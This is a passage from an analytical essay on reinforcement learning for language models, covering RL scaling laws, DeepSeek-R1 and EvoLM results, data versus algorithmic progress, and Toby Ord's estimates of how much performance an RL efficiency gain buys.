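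These results conflict less with Yue and colleagues' findings than they seem to. A move with a 4% probability has a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts, so raising it into the top three doesn't prove that the model gained a new ability. The comparison also starts from the fine-tuned model, which had already learned from another model's continuations and an engine's choices. Fine-tuning could have introduced moves that were very unlikely after pretraining alone, much as distillation can.

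### Consequences for the base-model route

If the base model does set a firm limit, better pretraining matters a lot for RL, and more RL can't replace it. A pretraining gain would raise the limit if it let the base model sometimes solve a wider range of problems.

If RL can turn very rare successes into common ones, a weaker base model could catch up on some tasks with enough training. Better pretraining would then help more by reducing the number of rollouts needed than by raising the final score.

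The speed of RL depends on the base model in both cases, because GRPO gives no training signal when every rollout in a group fails. So RL should need fewer rollouts when better pretraining makes useful but rare solutions more likely. The dispute is mainly about what happens late in training.

Current RLVR may often stop well short of that point. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms on competition mathematics, and with every one, pass@1 stayed more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. Even if that pass@256 is a true upper limit, something else limited those runs.

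## Model size, pretraining data and the response to RL

In the chess experiment, models with better pretraining gained more from RL, but none of the models had more than a billion parameters. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO on 63 language models from the Qwen2.5 family, which has seven sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used both the base models and the "instruct" versions, which had been fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained the models on more than 50,000 maths problems, arranged from easy to hard, and tested them on 500 other problems from the same collection.

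### Larger models gain more from each problem

Tan and colleagues measured the failure rate $L$, the share of test problems a model gets wrong, and fitted it with

$$\ln L = -k(N)\,\ln X + E(N) \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, and $X$ is either the number of training problems or the compute spent on RL. $E$ sets the height of the line, and $k$, called learning efficiency, sets its steepness. As models grow, $k$ approaches the limit $K_{\max}$, and $N_0$ is the model size at which $k$ is half of $K_{\max}$.

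For base models, with $X$ as the number of problems, a fit to models of up to 32 billion parameters gave $K_{\max} = 0.163$ and $N_0 = 17$ billion. The fit predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's learning curve well. With these values, a model with 7 billion parameters has a $k$ of 0.163/(1 + 17/7), or 0.048, and one with 72 billion has a $k$ of 0.132. Lowering the failure rate by a tenth takes $(1/0.9)^{1/k}$ times as many problems.

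| Parameters | $k$ | Fall in failure rate when problems double | Increase in problems for a tenth fewer failures |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 billion | 0.024 | 1.7% | 74× |
| 7 billion | 0.048 | 3.2% | 9.2× |
| 14 billion | 0.074 | 5.0% | 4.2× |
| 32 billion | 0.106 | 7.1% | 2.7× |
| 72 billion | 0.132 | 8.7% | 2.2× |

The larger models also started with lower failure rates, so they would reach almost any target with fewer training problems. After RL, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 33.8% of the test problems, and the 72-billion-parameter base model solved 60.7%.

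The slopes are nearly the same when $X$ is compute. But the 72-billion-parameter model uses about ten times as much compute per token as the 7-billion-parameter one, so it trains on far fewer problems with the same amount of compute. This is why the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of it at first.

The gain from size flattens beyond 32 billion parameters. Going from 14 to 32 billion raises $k$ by 45%, but going from 32 to 72 billion, nearly the same proportional increase, raises it by only 24%. The evidence for a limit is fairly weak, because the formula flattens by construction and only one of the models is larger than 32 billion. Another fit to the same runs gives $K_{\max} = 0.135$ and $N_0 = 11.5$ billion, which makes the largest model's $k$ 2.3 times that of the 7-billion-parameter model instead of 2.8 times. Tan and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every size, which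 may have suited some sizes better than others.

If the flattening is real, forecasts based on experiments with small models could overstate how much pretraining gains speed up RL at the largest AI companies. Suppose a threefold pretraining gain has the same effect as a threefold budget, which a developer would spend on a model 1.7 times as large, trained on 1.7 times as much text. The increase in size alone would raise $k$ by 43% for a model that starts at 7 billion parameters and by 9% for one that starts at 72 billion.

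### Faster learning or more to learn

Part of the difference in $k$ comes from the choice of measure. Suppose RL raises every model's odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, in proportion to $D^{\beta}$, where $D$ is the number of problems and $\beta$ is the same for all sizes. Since $L = 1 - p$, the slope is then

$$-\frac{d \ln L}{d \ln D} = \beta p$$

A model that solves more problems has a steeper slope, even though the odds of solving a problem improve at the same pace for all the models. After RL, the largest model's pass rate was 1.8 times that of the 7-billion-parameter model, so this effect alone could account for a factor of 1.8 in the 2.8-fold difference in $k$.

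In an appendix, Tan and colleagues try a second formula that separates speed from the size of the possible gain:

$$L = F(N) + \frac{\lambda(N)}{1 + (D/D_0(N))^{\beta}}$$

$F$ is the failure rate that remains however long RL continues, $\lambda$ is the largest reduction RL can achieve, and $D_0$ is the number of problems needed for half that reduction. The equation was fitted to the first 30% of each run.

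| Parameters | Largest reduction in failure rate, $\lambda$ | Problems for half of it, $D_0$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 billion | 0.073 | 5,110 |
| 7 billion | 0.188 | 3,726 |
| 14 billion | 0.252 | 4,555 |
| 32 billion | 0.328 | 3,576 |
| 72 billion | 0.308 | 5,862 |

The possible gain grows more than fourfold between 3 and 32 billion parameters, but $D_0$ shows no clear trend. On this reading, a larger model has more to gain from RL and reaches half of that gain after about as many problems as a small one. It still needs fewer rollouts to reach a fixed score, apparently because its ceiling is higher rather than because it approaches the ceiling faster. Tan and colleagues consider several parts of the formula poorly determined, and 30% of a run is little data for estimating a ceiling.

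Their experiments also show why problems and rollouts need to be counted separately. Training up to 25 times on a small set of problems worked about as well as training once on a large set, but at 100 repetitions the model overfitted. Each repetition produces new rollouts, so a developer short of environments can get much more out of the existing ones by using more compute. Sampling more rollouts per problem, up to 32, also lowered the failure rate for a given number of problems, though fewer rollouts per problem worked better when compute was limited.

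All of these gains were in mathematics. Scores rose on four outside maths benchmarks, from the grade-school problems of GSM8K to the AIME competition, but barely changed on coding and science questions. On logic puzzles, some of the larger models got worse. Forecasters therefore can't use the fitted values of $k$ to predict how quickly larger models would learn other tasks.

### The evidence from DeepSeek-R1

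Greenblatt cited the DeepSeek-R1 paper as support for the idea that smarter models learn from fewer samples, but did not say which results he meant. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares two ways of improving the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. One was RL for more than 10,000 steps on maths, coding and science problems. The other was distillation on about 800,000 examples, produced mostly with the much larger DeepSeek-R1 model.

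| Training of the 32B base model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RL | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Each RL step used 512 rollouts, so the RL run used more than five million. Distillation reached higher scores with less than a sixth as many examples, each of which the model saw two or three times. This shows that a good written answer is more informative than a reward of 0 or 1, because the model can learn from every token. Both methods started from the same base model, so the comparison isn't evidence that a smarter model learns faster. The count of examples also leaves out the rollouts that DeepSeek-R1 needed before it could write the answers used for distillation.

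A comparison between two RL runs in the same paper is more directly relevant to Greenblatt's claim. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with RL from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. The run lasted 10,400 steps with the same 512 rollouts per step, or about 5.3 million in total, and raised the AIME 2024 score from 15.6% to 77.9%. The 32-billion-parameter model finished at 47.0% after a similar number of rollouts.

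This evidence supports the claim but has large gaps. DeepSeek doesn't report the smaller model's learning curve or its AIME score before RL, so one can't count rollouts from the point where the two models were equal. DeepSeek also doubled the larger model's answer length limit after step 8,200, and the model's score jumped when the limit changed. The two runs used different learning rates as well. Even without these differences, comparing two models from different companies can't show whether size, pretraining text or pretraining algorithms made one respond better to RL.

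DeepSeek also reports that, early in the project, RL did not meaningfully improve the AIME results of two smaller models, a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Their answers became longer but repetitive. RL worked once the company switched to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek recommends large base models to anyone who wants to run RL without fine-tuning first.

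Size can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek later got RL to work on another 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-Math-7B. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own instruct version. Qwen2-Math is a mathematics model, and its training text could well have made the difference. DeepSeek chose it because it came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, and so could not have been trained on the written reasoning of models like o1.

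### Similar sizes, different responses

Tan and colleagues provide a more controlled comparison between model families. They repeated their experiment with the same GRPO settings on four instruct models from Meta's Llama 3 family, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The same formula fitted well, but with different values. With $X$ as the number of problems, $K_{\max}$ was 0.087 for Llama and 0.148 for the Qwen instruct models. By these fits, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model needs about 4.1 times as many problems to reduce its failures by a tenth, while the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model needs 2.7 times as many. Their best pass rates were about 50% and 59%, respectively. At around 7 or 8 billion parameters, the two families have nearly the same fitted slope.

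Tan and colleagues conclude that the optimisation process, rather than particular properties of the base model, governs how RL scales. Their results support this for the shape of the curve, but its steepness, which a forecaster needs to know, depends on the model family.

Pretraining text is an obvious possible cause of the difference. In *EvoLM* (2025), Qi, Nie and colleagues varied it directly by training more than 100 models from scratch with the same type of architecture. They first trained each model on general web text. Most models then had continued pretraining, which is further next-token prediction, on mathematical text before fine-tuning on worked solutions and RL with PPO. The table shows average accuracy on two maths benchmarks for models trained on the same 42 billion tokens of mathematical text.

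| Parameters | General text, tokens | Before RL | After RL | Gain from RL |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 12.1% | 18.0% | 5.9 points |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 12.8% | 17.5% | 4.7 points |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 14.1% | 20.1% | 6.0 points |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 11.3% | 15.7% | 4.4 points |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 22.0% | 27.8% | 5.8 points |

Training the smaller model on four times as much general text barely changed its gain from RL. Mathematical text had a clearer effect. Qi and colleagues varied the amount and found that the gain from RL tended to grow with it. With no mathematical text, the model sometimes did worse after RL than after fine-tuning alone, for instance on pass@16.

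In the chess experiment, longer pretraining made RL more effective, but there every additional token came from a chess game. If additional text helps RL mainly when it resembles the RL task, the two results agree. The table also limits what one can conclude from size. The first-stage pretraining of the 1-billion-parameter model on 320 billion tokens took about as much compute as that of the 4-billion-parameter model on 80 billion, and the smaller model did better both before and after RL. A larger model has an advantage only if it has also had enough training. (These differences are small, and a gain of 4.4 points may not really be lower than one of 6.0.)

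Other researchers have studied what a base model has to learn before RL can help it. Gandhi and colleagues (2025) link the different responses of Qwen and Llama models to reasoning habits the models have before RL starts. *OctoThinker* (2025) changes how a model responds to RL by first training it on chosen text. RL can reinforce a habit such as checking work only if the base model already does it now and then, because there must be attempts to reward in which checking leads to the right answer.

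Results on Qwen models also need some caution, because Shao and colleagues (2025) found that some of these models improve under RL even when the rewards carry no information about which answers are right. A model can't learn mathematics from such rewards, so RL must be bringing out something it learned earlier. Some of the gains in Tan and colleagues' main experiment could have the same source, which would make Qwen models look quicker to learn from rewards than they are. The Llama runs are a useful check, since the larger models had steeper slopes there too.

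The same problem affects comparisons between RL algorithms or optimisers. If a Qwen model improves almost regardless of the reward, two optimisers may tie because the task hardly tests how well they use the reward. Mukherjee and colleagues found that AdamW and SGD also tied on a Llama model, so their result doesn't depend entirely on Qwen.

### Better data counted as better algorithms

If pretraining text has so much influence on RL, it matters how much of the measured progress in pretraining came from better text. Epoch AI includes both better data and better algorithms in software progress, and concedes that the usual name, "algorithmic progress", is probably a misnomer. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data accounts for a large part of this progress. He notes that Qwen3 performs far better than Llama 2 with almost the same architecture and training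 setup. He attributes nearly all of the difference to a training set that is larger and, above all, closer to the tasks used to test models.

Beren presents this as a judgement from experience and gives no measurements. The comparison also slightly overstates the case, because part of the gain comes from the extra compute needed to use a larger training set, rather than from efficiency. He proposed testing old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han's experiment uses nearly the same design and supports his judgement at small scale.

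An odd result in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* shows how much "better data" depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a collection of 22 sources including scientific papers, patents and computer code, did much worse than those trained on OpenWebText, an older and simpler set of web pages. Patel and Han think the specialised sources helped little on benchmarks written in ordinary English. A developer who planned to use RL to teach a model to program might well have preferred the Pile.

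They also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text. Strict filtering leaves a smaller corpus, so a long training run would have to repeat it many times, which can do more harm than lower average quality. Their 12-fold gain from data may therefore shrink at the scale of commercial models.

A trend based on loss on a fixed text, such as Ho and colleagues' estimate, captures only some of this progress. Cleaner and more varied prose lowers the loss on Wikipedia articles, but text chosen for other purposes can raise it. Suppose the developer of the one-billion-parameter model in the C4 example replaces half of its 20 billion tokens with worked maths solutions, and these contribute nothing to predicting ordinary web pages. The formula then gives

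$$1.869 + 0.349 + 0.347 \times 2^{0.353} = 2.661$$

compared with 2.565 before. Since halving the useful tokens has the same effect as halving the compute, the trend would register a compute-equivalent gain of one half, a step backwards. Yet the new model would probably respond much better to RL on maths problems. Real maths text would help a little with ordinary prose, so the measured loss of efficiency would be smaller, but a fixed text about other subjects would still miss the benefit.

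Beren thinks data also helped make RL on language models possible. Base models became good enough to earn some reward from the start, so RL no longer had to find its first successes by chance. He also counts RL environments and expert-written examples as data. In 2025, he put the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, at around $1 billion each, most of it from AI companies. This kind of progress saves compute partly by paying people, and a compute-equivalent gain doesn't include that cost.

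He also sees signs that the balance is shifting back towards algorithms, such as DeepSeek's more efficient attention and the growing use of Muon. Unlike those changes, better pretraining text can help RL only by improving the base model, and how much it helps depends on how closely the text matches what RL is meant to teach.

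## How much performance an RL efficiency gain buys

Making RL three times as efficient has the same effect as tripling RL compute. How much that improves a model depends on how quickly its performance rises with compute. In October 2025, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that it rises very slowly. If he is right, even a pretraining gain that carried over to RL in full would improve models only modestly.

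### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two graphs of the model's score on AIME. One plots the score against the compute used for RL, and the other against the compute used to answer the questions (inference compute), both on logarithmic scales. By Ord's reading, roughly 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while roughly 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in RL compute therefore raised the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute.

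A later OpenAI chart covers four factors of ten in RL compute, three from o1's training and one from o3's. The score on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points for each tenfold increase. The first chart gives 16.5 points, and Ord's factor of 10,000 corresponds to 15. (Without rounding, the two charts imply factors of about 7,400 and 4,300.)

Ord also compares finished models. o3 needs about a third as many reasoning tokens as o1 to reach the same score, and he estimates that it used ten times as much RL compute. Ten times as much RL compute therefore seems to be worth about three times as much inference. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3, but this is weaker evidence because OpenAI has not said how much RL compute GPT-5 used. Finished models can also differ in ways other than their RL training.

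Ord relies on two earlier estimates that using 100 times as much training compute improves performance about as much as using 1,000 times as much inference compute. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference does for the same gain, so Ord's educated guess is that a gain the size of one GPT generation would take about 1,000,000 times as much RL compute.

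### What a threefold gain is worth

When a model scores between 20% and 80% on AIME, an efficiency gain of a factor $f$ is equivalent to multiplying RL compute by $f$, so it adds about $15 \log_{10} f$ percentage points. If a threefold yearly pretraining gain carried over fully to RL, it would add about 7 points a year, or roughly two of the 30 problems. The last column of the table assumes that better RL recipes have doubled the slope since o1.

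| Yearly gain in RL efficiency | Points a year at Ord's slope | Points a year at twice the slope |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3× | 7.2 | 14.3 |
| 2× | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 1.6× | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| 1.24× | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Patel and Han measured an efficiency gain of about 1.6x from better recipes and better text together, and 1.24x from better recipes alone. Only the gain from recipes can transfer directly to RL. A gain of 1.4 points is less than half an AIME problem.

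Ord's comparison of RL with pretraining gives a second measure that applies beyond AIME. If 1,000 times as much RL compute helps as much as ten times as much pretraining compute, an RL efficiency gain of $f$ is equivalent to a pretraining gain of $f^{1/3}$. A threefold gain in RL is then equivalent to only a 1.44-fold gain in pretraining.

This also changes how large an error a forecaster makes by assuming that nothing carries over. Suppose research makes pretraining three times as efficient. With full transfer to RL, the developer gets the equivalent of 3 × 1.44, or 4.3, times as much pretraining compute. With no transfer, it still gets the equivalent of 3 times as much, which improves performance as much as increasing the compute for both stages by a factor of $3^{3/4}$, or 2.3. The overall gain without transfer was only 1.5 in the earlier example of evenly split compute, but that example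 measured the compute needed to repeat the same two training runs, not the performance a developer can reach. The worse RL scales, the less it matters for performance whether pretraining gains carry over to it.

### How little a reward tells the model

Ord connects the shallow slope to a point he made in an earlier essay, published by Oxford AIGI, about how little information RL provides. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a right-or-wrong reward carries on average

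$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At a success rate of 50%, that is exactly 1 bit, the maximum. At 1%, it is only 0.08 bits, because the model nearly always fails and another failure tells it almost nothing.

A token of text could in principle provide about 16 bits of information, since GPT-4 chooses from roughly 100,000 possible tokens. Most tokens are fairly predictable from the preceding text, so Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. At one bit per 10,000 tokens, RL provides 30,000 times less information per token. For agents that write a million tokens before learning whether they succeeded, it provides 3,000,000 times less.

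The same formula suggests that pretraining gains carry over to RL through the base model. If a better base model raises the success rate from 1% to 10%, the information per rollout rises from 0.08 to 0.47 bits, nearly sixfold. The same change produces a similar, sevenfold increase in usable groups under GRPO.

John Schulman and his colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines make a related argument in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). The reward enters the policy gradient only through the advantage $R - b$, a single number. Whatever an update $G$ reveals about the unknown reward function $\mathcal{R}$ has to come through that number:

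$$I(G;\mathcal{R} \mid \text{history}) \le H(\text{advantage})$$

Here $I$ is the information that one quantity gives about another. If the advantage can take $n$ distinguishable values, the limit is $\log_2 n$ bits, regardless of model size or rollout length.

They tested a consequence of this with LoRA. At rank 1, the smallest size, LoRA's added matrices give Llama-3.1-8B about 3 million trainable parameters. At one bit per attempt, an RL run with 10,000 maths problems and 32 attempts at each provides at most 320,000 bits, so rank 1 should have plenty of room to store them. Rank 1 performed as well as training the whole model. In supervised fine-tuning, where every token provides information, low-rank versions fell behind once the training data exceeded their capacity.

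The contrast supports the claim that RL gives a model little to store. It doesn't show that the model learns slowly, because the experiment compared training methods rather than amounts of compute. Thinking Machines also limit the claim to policy-gradient methods. An agent that learned to predict its next observation could get much more information from each episode. Partial credit could help too, though Ord doubts that a model could get more than a few useful bits from a finer score.

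### Why few bits need not mean a shallow slope

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME score rose by 62 points during RL, although the rewards for its 5.3 million rollouts provided at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte. By Ord's rough figures, GPT-4's pretraining provided about $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits, more than five million times as many. If bits from the two stages were equally useful, RL would have had no visible effect. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls the success of RL puzzling for this reason.

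Ord acknowledged much of this in the earlier essay. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and some bits are worth far more than others. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is worth very little. A model can also learn from a single bit which of two methods to use, even if learning each method took billions of pretraining tokens. Better pretraining would then make each bit more valuable by giving the model better methods to choose from.

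Ord attributes RL's success to its narrowness. RL can make a model very good at the tasks it is trained on, but he expects it to bring fewer unplanned improvements on other tasks than pretraining did. If he is right, benchmark scores on mathematics and coding overstate how much an RL efficiency gain improves the model as a whole.

In an online discussion of Ord's slope estimate, one reader pointed out that a constant shortage of information can't explain a shallow slope. If RL always needs 10,000 times as much compute per bit as pretraining, its curve moves to the right on a logarithmic compute axis but stays just as steep. The curve flattens only if the information gained per unit of compute falls during training.

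Ord agreed that his explanation didn't quite fit, and suggested that longer answers might explain the rest. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew from about 500 tokens to 9,000 over roughly 8,000 steps. If answer length rises in proportion to the number of steps, total compute rises with the square of that number. Using 100 times as much compute would then allow only ten times as many steps, which would halve the slope. A developer who kept answers short could avoid some of this loss, at least on tasks that don't need long answers.

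The same reader guessed that RL would need 1.5 to 2 times, rather than 3 times, as many factors of ten as pretraining for the same improvement.

| Factors of ten in RL per factor of ten in pretraining | RL compute for one GPT generation | Pretraining value of a 3× RL gain | Pretraining value of a 1.24× RL gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 (Ord) | 1,000,000× | 1.44× | 1.07× |
| 2 | 10,000× | 1.73× | 1.11× |
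| 1.5 | 1,000× | 2.08× | 1.15× |

The reader's estimates reduce the compute needed for a GPT-sized gain by a factor of 100 to 1,000, so they matter a great deal for Ord's forecast. They matter less for the question of transfer, because if only a factor of 1.24 carries over, it adds little performance in every row.

### How far to trust the slope

In its February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI objected that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and that the slopes are based on only a handful of points. The paper version of Ord's essay answers the first objection by reproducing a later OpenAI graph that marks the relative compute and confirms the hundredfold range. The slopes are still based on few points, and both training curves come from one company and one mathematics competition. Ord argues that other leading developers can't be scaling RL much better, because their models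 are about as good as OpenAI's. This is weak evidence, since the companies could differ in how much compute they use for RL.

The choice of benchmark also affects the result, because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds of solving a problem by 16, from 1:4 to 4:1. If that gain is spread evenly over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, each tenfold increase doubles the odds. A threefold efficiency gain would then raise a score of 50% to 58%, but 90% only to 92.6% and 5% only to 6.8%. The estimate of 7 points a year therefore applies only to scores near the middle of the scale.

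Returns can look very different on a measure without an upper limit, such as the length of task a model can complete. In a February 2026 reply to *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ord noted that for some models this length at first grows as the fifth power of inference compute, or faster, before returns become poor. Those data concern inference rather than RL, but they show why a slope measured on AIME may not apply to long tasks.

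Even on mathematics, the slope varies a lot between experiments. Ord's slope corresponds to a steepness $B$ of 0.30 in the sigmoid law that Khatri and colleagues use, if the floor is zero and the ceiling is 100%. Their recipe had a $B$ of 1.92, more than six times as high. The two values aren't directly comparable, because their test problems resembled the training problems and their curve had a ceiling of 61%. A steeper curve also reaches its ceiling sooner, so the higher $B$ doesn't mean that RL can keep improving that fast.

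Epoch AI makes a similar point, citing a study of RL scaling in which a newer recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable benchmarks. The study used far less compute than OpenAI did, however. Epoch AI also argues that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient for o1 and o3, when RL was a small part of the total cost. Both points suggest that Ord's slope is out of date, but neither gives a current value. Epoch AI attributes much of the likely progress since those models to better and more varied tasks and environments, which are not pretraining gains carried over to RL.

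Ord argues that most of the benefit of RL comes from letting models use longer reasoning productively, about 30 times longer in one comparison, and that the developer pays for this every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI's other main objection is that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months.

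This fall in cost makes long reasoning less of a lasting problem, but it gives little evidence of how steeply performance rises with RL compute. Smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones, more efficient inference software and better chips all contribute to it. Epoch AI also accepts that, for tasks a model can already solve with enough reasoning, extra inference is often a better use of compute than extra RL.

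### Meta's curves and RL's share of compute

In April 2026, Meta published RL scaling curves for its model Muse Spark. Both pass@1 and pass@16 rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps. This supports Ord's assumption that each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. The rise in pass@16 also suggests that RL did more than make the model choose its usual answers more consistently.

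The curves are less useful for checking his slope. Meta measured these scores on the training data, so they don't show how much the model improved on new problems. The horizontal axis counts steps rather than compute, and if answers became longer during training, the curve would be flatter when plotted against compute. Meta describes the results as "smooth, predictable gains", but that refers to their stability rather than the steepness of the curve.

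Meta also claims that Muse Spark matches Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the compute. According to Fortune (2026), Meta attributes this to better architecture, optimisation and data curation. At Ord's exchange rate, a tenfold pretraining gain improves performance as much as using 1,000 times as much RL compute. But Meta changed both its pretraining and its RL system during the same nine-month rebuild, so the published results can't show whether the pretraining changes made RL more efficient.

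Developers can make up for a shallow slope by using more RL compute, but this becomes harder as RL's share of training compute grows. Ord gives the example of a model whose RL uses 1% as much compute as its pretraining. Increasing RL compute tenfold then raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once RL and pretraining use equal amounts, a tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by 5.5.

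AI companies rarely publish RL's share of their training compute. A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company already used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. In November, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to that point but not quite there. The latest public estimate seems to be from February 2026, when Ord said in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) that RL compute could grow about tenfold before matching pretraining. That would put RL at about 9% of training compute at the time. Ord thinks companies could afford roughly another tenfold increase after that, and he expects a noticeable slowdown in 2027 or later.

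Ord also suggests that the best split of compute between pretraining, RL and inference might be about 3:1:2, in proportion to how much each improves capabilities per doubling of compute. RL would then take a quarter of training compute, which is within the 20% to 28% range that Shen and colleagues calculated for chess models. The agreement could be a coincidence, because Ord's ratio follows from his rough exchange rates.

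None of this rules out faster progress from better algorithms. Ord uses "compute scaling" to mean adding more GPUs, and he expects AI researchers to matter more as that becomes harder. But an efficiency gain improves performance only as much as the equivalent increase in compute would. If RL efficiency tripled every year, it would take 12.6 years to get the equivalent of 1,000,000 times as much RL compute from efficiency gains alone. If it grew by a factor of 1.24 a year, it would take 64 years.

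In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt estimates that a fourfold gain in effective compute is worth about half a year of AI progress. Combining this estimate with Ord's exchange rate makes a threefold gain in RL efficiency worth about seven weeks, and a 1.24-fold gain about nine days. Both conversions are rough guesses. With the online reader's lowest estimate of the penalty, the threefold gain would be worth about 14 weeks.

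A developer could instead use the gain to save money. If RL takes 9% of training compute, making it three times as efficient reduces the total by 6%. If RL and pretraining take equal amounts, the same gain reduces it by a third. The percentage saved is smaller if the developer also pays to build RL environments. Greenblatt thinks it could be reasonable to spend about as much on building an environment as on the compute to train on it. In that case, a threefold gain in compute efficiency would reduce the cost of RL by a third rather than two thirds.
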